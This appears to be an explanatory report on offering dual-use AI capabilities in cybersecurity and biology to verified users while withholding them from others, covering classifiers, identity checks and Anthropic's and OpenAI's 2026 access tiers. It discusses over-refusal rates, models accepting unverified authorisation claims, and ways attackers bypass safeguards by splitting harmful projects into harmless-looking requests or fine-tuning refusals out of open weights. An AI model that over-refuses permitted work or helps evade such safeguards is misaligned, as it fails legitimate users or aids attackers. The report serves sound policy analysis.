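# Can powerful AI capabilities be offered to trusted users and withheld from malicious ones?

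## What would it take to give a capability to some users and not to others?

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The usual example is finding flaws in software. A company can use a model to find and repair flaws in its own code, but a criminal could use the same model to find those flaws and break in. In biology, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that its strongest models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability helps people design gene therapies, but it could also help malicious users design dangerous viruses. Developers would like to offer such abilities to trusted users and withhold them from malicious ones. How well they can do this depends first of all on where they keep the model.

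Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. Moving to open weights is the only step that can't be reversed. A website can delete its copy of the weights, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved the file can pass it on.

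### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI faced this problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses, and OpenAI withheld the full model. It published a smaller version, about 8 percent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions, pausing to see what people did with each. Selected partners in AI and security research got the biggest versions early.

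Under this arrangement, OpenAI could withhold only the versions it had not yet released. In August it said that malicious use of the 774-million-weight model, which was already public and could not be taken back, might still change its mind about releasing the largest one. In November it published everything. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a little chosen text) to write propaganda. The company also conceded that motivated people could build such a model without its help. Perhaps the caution worked, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Either way, staged release mostly affected when people got access, with partners getting it six months before the public.

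When GPT-3, a much stronger model, came out in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most people to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse after release. It admitted only approved customers and uses, and reviewed each application before it went live. Since OpenAI also had a commercial motive for restricting access, there is some reason to doubt the safety motive. The third reason does have some support, though. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using its models. If the weights had been public, those groups could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI.

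*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave a name and a theory to the practice of letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without handing over the model itself. Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who shares how-to information has little control over how it is used, because the recipient knows either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, since its output was often offensive. The chatbot didn't work as released, but users who found substitute code online could run it in full. A developer who hosts the model as a tool can allow some uses and block others.

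Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape those limits. Shevlane classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure" because the model had no controls on modification, and counts the GPT-3 API as an early case of structured access. Shevlane also suggests the possibility of tiered access, which gives different groups of users different capabilities. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were running such programmes.

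One objection is that this leaves a few companies deciding who may do what. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead, and argues that publishing the weights lets everyone use a model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. That is a fair point about what "democratisation" means, but the companies remain in charge until someone builds those institutions.

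### One request, four points of control

The provider of a hosted model can control who can use a capability at four points: what the model learns, which requests it refuses, what a filter lets through, and who holds an account.

Suppose two people send an AI model the same program and ask it to find the flaws. One maintains the program, a free software library that thousands of products rely on, and wants to repair it. The other breaks into computer systems for a living and knows which companies run the library. It is hard to help only the first person, because both want the same correct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) used nearly the same example to explain why restrictions on hacking help had got in the way of honest security work.

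**What the model learned.** The provider can leave material about software attacks out of the training data (data filtering), or change the trained model so that it loses the skill (unlearning). Both senders then get an equally poor answer. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls unlearning non-contextual because it takes no account of who is asking. A provider could train a separate model for each class of customer, but Wybitul judges this impractical, since it might mean maintaining dozens of models. Data filtering may also not work for hacking in the first place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list as an open question whether it can limit an offensive skill so closely intertwined with the defensive one.

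Developers train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI gives stealing credentials as an example. But a request to find flaws in software could be legitimate or malicious. If a maintainer adds "I maintain this library", a model trained to weigh context may answer more freely, but an attacker can type the same thing. The model has only the user's own words to go on, so refusal training mainly stops attackers who reveal their intent.

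A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges risky. The provider can make it stricter or looser. A strict classifier blocks legitimate requests like the maintainer's, which is called over-refusal, while a loose one allows harmful requests like the burglar's for the list of flaws, which is called under-refusal.

Anthropic set its classifiers strictly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, in which case a weaker model answered instead. Five months later Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic described as equally strong. So a good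 part of over-refusal seems to be classifier error, which engineering can reduce. But the maintainer and the burglar send identical messages, so no classifier that reads only those messages can tell them apart.

The maintainer will probably ask next for a patch, while the burglar may ask for working attack code and then for help moving through a victim's network. Anthropic designed its classifiers to also cover those later steps of an attack. This helps, but Wybitul describes adversaries who split a harmful project into questions that each look harmless, and a skilled burglar may need nothing from the model beyond the first list.

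**Who holds an account.** Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify who a customer is, and sometimes why they want a service. The maintainer can point to years of public work on the library. This information comes from outside the conversation and is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and opening particular categories to users with matching credentials. For moderate risks, that might mean an identity check costing less than two dollars per user, useful mainly for deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. For high risks, it might mean a biosafety certificate.

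A provider uses a KYC check to decide how to set the other controls for an account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. The provider treats an approved customer as a trusted user based on evidence about identity and stated purpose, but that evidence can't establish what the customer will do with the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its own programme, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

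Providers use several of these controls together, an approach known as defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the controls to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the one before. This works when the holes are in different places. For the burglar's request, the holes in refusal training and the classifier overlap considerably because both depend on the sender's own words, so the provider has to rely mostly on the account check.

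Almost none of this works for an open-weight model. As Casper and colleagues explain, anyone who holds the weights can easily disable an external filter, and the developer generally has no way to monitor use or check customers. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. The most durable protection left is to keep the model from learning the capability in the first place, but enough further training on enough data can overcome even that. They think the realistic aim is to make such tampering difficult.

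### The people a scheme has to stop

Malicious users have very different means, so a control that stops one may barely inconvenience another. How much each would gain also matters. This gain, called uplift, is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available sources give, so the same answer can give a beginner a lot of uplift and an expert almost none.

A curious amateur has little skill and probably not much patience. AI could help the amateur a lot, since they could do little alone, but a small obstacle, such as a refusal or a request for identification, may be enough to make them give up.

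Criminal groups have money at stake, and they can keep trying after a refusal, open another account after a ban, or buy somebody else's credentials. Anthropic expects people who profit from cyberattacks to work to find bypasses, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. It thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal bypass, meaning one that works across a whole class of harmful tasks. Its stated goal is to make such bypasses slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This goal is sensible against groups that operate as businesses, because they will give up on a method that costs more than it earns. How much protection it provides depends on how much a group stands to gain and what other tools it can get.

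A state intelligence service has its own experts, so any single answer is likely to give it less uplift. It can also get around account checks by setting up a plausible front company, developing its own model, or trying to steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. When OpenAI shut out the state-linked hackers, it took away a convenient tool and learned something about how they worked, but it is much less clear whether they lost the capability. Experts can still gain some uplift, however. Anthropic gave concern about well-resourced actors doing dangerous biological research as one reason for blocking most biology requests on Fable 5.

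Rogue insiders are hard to stop with any scheme built on trust. An employee of an approved security firm has a real job and a good reason to ask for flaws in software, so they pass the account check, and the provider has already loosened the other safeguards for that customer. The provider may still notice the misuse while it is happening or afterwards. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks that stretch across many requests. An insider at the developer could do more harm by copying the model's weights, because no filter or account check would apply to the copy. Preventing that requires security inside the company, since stricter customer checks would not stop an employee.

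Governments have pursued a similar arrangement for encrypted data, called exceptional access, which builds in a way for an authorised party, usually the police or an intelligence agency, to read the data. It is a fair test case for AI because it was also meant to give a capability only to authorised users and had to keep it from much the same adversaries.

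## How far can beneficial uses be told apart from dangerous ones?

The maintainer and the burglar are hard to tell apart because they send the same request, but many requests are easier to judge. Hospital security staff rarely need help writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and few criminals want help installing security updates. Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and it is high when a provider has enough information to allow most of a capability's good uses and block most of its bad ones. That information could come from the task, the target or scale of the work, or the identity of the person asking.

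### The task

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The main test is how much more a task helps attackers than defenders. Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, and intends to allow tasks with almost no potential for abuse, such as debugging and analysing logs. Some prohibited tasks also have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software, for example, but prohibits it because the potential harm is high and real attackers often do it.

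Most of the difficulty lies in the two middle categories, and it varies with the stage of the work. Software companies, volunteer maintainers, security firms and criminals all want to find flaws, and it is rarely clear from a request why someone wants to find one. Anthropic has had to rely on indirect clues. For Fable 5, it used how hard a flaw was to find. The classifiers were meant to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models could find, since attackers would gain little from them, and to block searches for flaws that only the strongest models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify, so by that standard those flaws mattered little.

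The problem with this rule is that defenders, too, gain most from the flaws that nothing else can find. Pogorelec cites a security firm's report that other frontier models had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. It also seems hard for a classifier to judge how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

In September 2026, Anthropic changed which searches for software flaws it blocks. Under the safeguards that its *System Card* (2026) describes for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, everyone may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that most customers receive. The reasoning is that people who defend a program usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the binary. This helps tell defenders from attackers when a commercial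 program's source is secret, but not when the program is a free library whose source attackers can download too. Anthropic also acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries.

Maintainers and attackers both need to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, maintainers to avoid chasing false alarms and attackers to learn which flaws are worth their time. Both may ask for an input that makes the program crash. The path from that crash to a working attack is gradual, so any cut-off along it would be somewhat arbitrary. ExploitBench, a test Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, marks 16 steps along the path, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic's published categories mention finding flaws and developing exploits, but they don't list confirmation separately.

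Patching is much easier to tell apart from dangerous uses. Everybody who writes or runs software needs it, a request to repair a known flaw has an obvious defensive purpose, and the answer is mainly useful to someone who can change the software. Anthropic classes the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign. But a released patch can still help attackers, who may learn from it what is wrong with copies that people haven't updated. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 flawed versions of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patches that fix them. With its safeguards off, the model produced full working attacks in 222 of 410 runs.

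An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never intended. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, write exploits to show that a flaw matters. The text of a request makes it obvious that the user wants an exploit, but not what the user wants it for. However, fewer defenders need exploits than need lists of flaws, so blocking exploit requests hinders them less. Anthropic has kept this block for the general public, and Pogorelec reports that it still applied to Fable 5.2 in November.

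Some evidence also suggests that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. In an Anthropic test of about 830 starting points in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7 percent of trials, and Opus 5, a less capable model, did so in 79.4 percent. But Mythos 5.1 took control of what the program did next on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a second test, which started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote full exploits in 98 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4 percent.

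If these results hold more widely, a provider can give the public a model that finds ordinary flaws about as well as its best model but is considerably worse at attacking. The first test may be too easy to show the full gap between the models at finding flaws, since every starting point had at least one known crash. Pogorelec reports that on a broader set of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and the weaker Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent.

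The last stage is running an intrusion: getting into a network, gaining more privileges and moving from machine to machine. Criminals do this, and so do penetration testers with the owner's permission. Anthropic calls such activities high-risk because testers design them to imitate an attack. It says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The model can't check a user's claim to have permission, and in its automated behavioural tests Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The purpose may become clear only when the intruder is already inside the network and asks the model to encrypt the victim's files or destroy data.

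When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, Sol found flaws and building blocks for exploits but did not produce a full working exploit by itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*.

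That is good news for defenders, but it describes what one model could do without help. A skilled attacker might be able to do what the model could not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged possible unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined Sol with other tools. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Sol matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

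OpenAI did not expect the defenders' advantage to be permanent either. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's warning that the opportunity "may narrow as offensive capabilities improve". Mythos 5.1's Firefox results, less than three months later, suggest the warning was right. But they come from another company's model, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, including the process sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do.

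### The target and the scale

A provider can also consider what system the user is working on. Anthropic puts security assessments of industrial control systems, core telephone networks and financial infrastructure in its high-risk category. It makes sense to be stricter about a power station than a small shop's website, because an attack on it could do far more damage. But a provider can learn little about a user's intentions from the target alone. The block also applies to the engineers who protect the power station, who have an especially strong need for help.

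For some crimes, scale is a more promising way to distinguish malicious use. OpenAI says, in the passage that thezvi quotes, that its safeguards focus on making malicious use at scale harder while leaving everyday security work possible. A criminal group that attacks thousands of companies has to make many requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice a pattern. But legitimate firms also scan thousands of systems for their clients, so volume alone is weak evidence of malice. Some harms also don't require scale, since one serious flaw in a widely used library may be enough for a major attack, and in biology a single successful project could be catastrophic.

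Adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) don't cause disease, and researchers use their outer shells to carry genes into patients' cells. A provider could in principle judge biology requests by their target, allowing work on AAVs and blocking work on dangerous viruses. Whether that would be safe depends on how far skill at working with one kind of virus carries over to another.

### A test on viral shells

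Anthropic tested part of this skill with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that develops shells for gene therapy. Dyno supplied 1,000 AAV shell sequences, each with a short insertion. According to Anthropic, a model had to estimate the probability that each altered shell would still assemble properly. It received no labelled examples for these sequences and could submit its predictions only once. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

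Anthropic ran the test under five conditions. In the simplest, the model had only its own biological reasoning, without a specialised protein model or a collection of sequences to learn from. In another, it could use ESM-2, a protein language model, which is trained on protein sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. In the remaining three, it had to train its own protein model, using a different set of public data in each. Each model made eight attempts per condition, with up to 24 hours of computing time and no internet access.

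The score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen shell that assembles higher than a randomly chosen shell that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic set its benchmark at the score that ESM-2 achieved when used in a basic way, and asked whether a general-purpose model could beat it by reasoning alone.

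When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported that its strongest models had outperformed protein language models at this task without being explicitly trained for it. Mythos 5.1 also passed the benchmark in September, with the highest score of any model tested in the reasoning-only condition.

Predicting which viral shell sequences are unlikely to work lets a gene-therapy company discard them and waste fewer experiments on the way to a treatment. Someone trying to design a dangerous virus could save effort in the same way. A filter that blocked the task would stop both, and a user can ask for shell sequences to be ranked without revealing what they plan to do later.

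Still, the test falls well short of showing that a model can design a dangerous virus. It had no human baseline, and shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Anthropic calls the ability "necessary but insufficient". In its wider biology tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely produced ideas that expert reviewers considered new, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. But it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

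Fable passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology. But Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 in the two conditions whose training data included AAV sequences. If Opus 5 answers such requests, the block may withhold less capability than it appears to, at least for this task.

### The person asking

If neither the task nor the target shows whether a request is dangerous, the remaining thing to judge is the person making it. Wybitul argues that for requests in a "grey zone", the harm depends on who is asking and why, and barely on the content. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect might need to know it too.

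Wybitul's scheme matches credentials to categories of content. Basic knowledge of pathogen biology would stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR would require the identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require the biosafety certificate. Experts would draw up the categories by breaking dangerous projects into components and estimating how often each is used for harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lists the ingredients of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves. When an answer can't be classified with confidence, the system could allow it but keep a more detailed log, or send it for a further safety review first.

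Asking for credentials has the clearest advantage in reducing over-refusal. If a provider asks for them only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. Reducing under-refusal burdens honest users more, since they would have to verify themselves for answers they now get freely. It may still be worth considering because attackers can split harmful projects into innocent-looking requests. Wybitul expects that refusing grey-zone requests by default would make this much harder, because the attacker would need real credentials.

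Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to 0.85 percent of queries. The estimate uses a dataset of a million anonymised conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose descriptions contained terms such as "virus", "genom" and "immune", after excluding a few misleading ones such as "nutri". A similar search for all of biology gave 2.98 percent. For comparison, Wybitul notes that an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused around 0.5 percent of queries.

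The estimate is rough and probably understates the effect on professional users. The conversations came from the free and Pro versions of Claude's app, so they leave out companies and laboratories that use the model through an API. But keywords such as "neuro" also match many conversations unrelated to pathogens, so the true share of pathogen questions would be smaller. Even with a low average, a few people, such as virologists, might meet the check every day while almost everyone else never sees it.

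Wybitul admits several limits. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. The scheme could exclude legitimate scientists if certificates are too hard to get or don't exist in their countries. Classifiers would miscategorize some answers, and linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. When Wybitul wrote in 2025, nobody had tested the proposed methods for sorting answers into these risk categories.

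### Which capabilities separate well, and which poorly

Classifiers can distinguish everyday health and education questions well from dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August, a rewritten classifier had cut the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Users could get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and Anthropic said the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If these results are right, most of the original diversions seem to have been unnecessary for safety.

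Beneficial and dangerous uses are hard to tell apart in professional biology. After the same update, Fable 5 still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. It also warns that sophisticated malicious users can present dangerous work as ordinary research. These examples are good evidence that the two kinds of work overlap, but they don't show how often anyone exploits the overlap.

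In cybersecurity, patching and routine defence are the easiest uses to distinguish from dangerous ones, and the most destructive acts are also fairly easy to recognise. Well-intentioned and malicious searches for flaws are hard to tell apart, but allowing such searches may still be right where defenders gain more than attackers. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws benefits defenders on balance. Exploit writing is easier to identify, but whether it is harmful, like most steps of an intrusion, depends on whether the user has permission.

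The evidence for these judgements comes largely from the developers themselves. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocked defensive work, Anthropic had a language model decide which past sessions were purely defensive. That model can't identify a user's real purpose any better than a classifier can, so it might count a well-disguised attacker as a defender. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that classifiers can recognise kinds of work, but much weaker evidence that they can tell malicious users from legitimate ones.

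Anthropic planned to keep Fable 5's blocks on penetration testing and exploit development until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew were acting in good faith. In October 2026, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, each meant for a different kind of work.

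## How do today's tiered-access programmes work?

Anthropic combined two older programmes, one for organisations it had selected and one for security professionals who applied, into a scheme with three access levels. OpenAI started with checks on individual users and later added a stricter level for businesses. The two companies now run fairly similar schemes, but they differ on whether an approved individual should get the strongest model.

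### From fifty partners to an application form

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The programme let selected companies use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to prepare their defences. CyberScoop reported that the first group had roughly 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Each had to meet strict security requirements before getting access, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

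Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The choice of partners makes sense for that purpose, because when an operating system maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never use the model.

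On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after judging its safeguards strong enough to do so. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned a third version for a small number of biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. Because all three versions used the same underlying model, Anthropic could create a tier by changing the filters instead of training another model.

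The US government has considerable influence over who gets the restricted versions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused both models for everyone within days of the June launch, after a White House directive to bar foreign nationals from them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, when Mythos 5.1 followed in September, only a set of US organisations could use it at first, while the company coordinated with the government on wider access.

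Until October, the Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then opened it to Mythos as well. Glasswing members moved to the top tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used. About 50 organisations could use a Mythos model in April, but by December a freelance bug hunter with a paid personal plan could apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days.

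Access has expanded more slowly in biology. Anthropic announced in August that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was developing with the US government. This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes only the biology safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

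### OpenAI's route

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. The programme based access on identity and trust, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only programme. OpenAI argued that many models with hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

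In April OpenAI named some of the participants in its programme, mostly large banks and security companies. It also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

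In August OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* described Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of Sol for confirming exploits and advanced research on software flaws.

GPT-6 Astra followed a few weeks later. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out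 of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September with stronger safeguards. It planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work first, and then to extend that access to Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company had flagged as potentially high-risk than from other users. This is a useful addition to tiered access because it doesn't depend on anyone applying.

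### The tiers as they now stand

Anyone with a Pro, Max, Ultra, Team or Enterprise plan can use Fable 5.2. Developers can also use it, at $8 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but still send flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

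Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak help page describe the tiers for security work. OpenAI uses "reduced refusals" to mean that the model turns down fewer security requests than it would for the public.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws, on models up to Mythos 5.2 | No exploit development; no default cap on an organisation's users |
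| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Testing critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
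| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic gives all three tiers its strongest models and varies which tasks the models will do. OpenAI also varies the model. By the end of November, Daybreak Blue relaxed the safeguards on the original Astra only for users whose organisation also had Red approval, and the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, required Red approval. An independent researcher approved only for Blue therefore had to do sensitive work on a weaker model. OpenAI's design limits what an individual who was wrongly approved can do. Anthropic's is more useful to honest individuals but relies more on filters to distinguish confirming a flaw from exploiting it, which is difficult because there is no sharp line between the two.

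**What applicants have to show.** An individual applying to Anthropic must provide government photo identification and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A security firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has a testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

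Anthropic also requires security controls, so that outsiders can't easily take over an approved account. For Red Team Access, these include company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce a few rules in software, such as the caps on users and a ban on long-lasting access keys. For others, such as the background checks, applicants attest that they comply.

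Even a verified organisation may be refused access. In its October terms, Anthropic said that it would consider whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI asks applicants whether they are a government body or work on behalf of one. It considers their identity, intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

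Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. Its biology safeguards also stay on, so an approved penetration tester who asks about virology meets the usual biology filters. OpenAI keeps some safeguards even in Daybreak Red, and forbids users from going beyond what a system's owner has authorised.

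Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how approved users can pass the capability on. A penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access can use it on its own systems, but needs separate approval from Anthropic to work for clients, which is presumably most of its business. OpenAI bars resale and customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval, but has a separate partner programme for companies that want to build products. Axios named Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that could use the models in products, managed services or work with customers.

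### What the response rates measure

OpenAI tested how often different versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. According to Axios, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent of them, ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5 percent, and Sol through Daybreak Blue to 2 percent.

These figures are good evidence that the two Daybreak tiers do different things. On this kind of work, Blue approval barely changed the response rate, while access to the specialised model changed it greatly. Since Blue removed the system-level guardrails around Sol with so little effect, most of the refusals probably came from the model's own training.

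Daybreak Blue may still be useful to defenders. The test used advanced, mostly offensive tasks, whereas OpenAI intends Blue for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. A defender who mainly does that work could see a large improvement that this test would not detect. The figures also don't measure the share of all security requests that Sol refuses, since few users spend their time chaining exploits.

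A response rate also doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. The 1.5 percent rate for ordinary Sol doesn't measure how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, because a determined attacker would rephrase a refused request. The test compares models, so it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI gives GPT-5.6-Cyber to the right people.

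### What the companies record, and how access ends

Anthropic keeps users' prompts to Fable and Mythos models, and the models' responses, for 30 days, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets as the default minimum. Automated systems examine the data, and staff can read a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after those systems flag it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company logs every time staff read a conversation, and that the reviewers can't alter the logs. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

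Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may hold their data, and many found this policy hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's systems still scan the records for signs of misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. In early December Anthropic was still preparing the general release, and meanwhile let some eligible customers use the models without storing data. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

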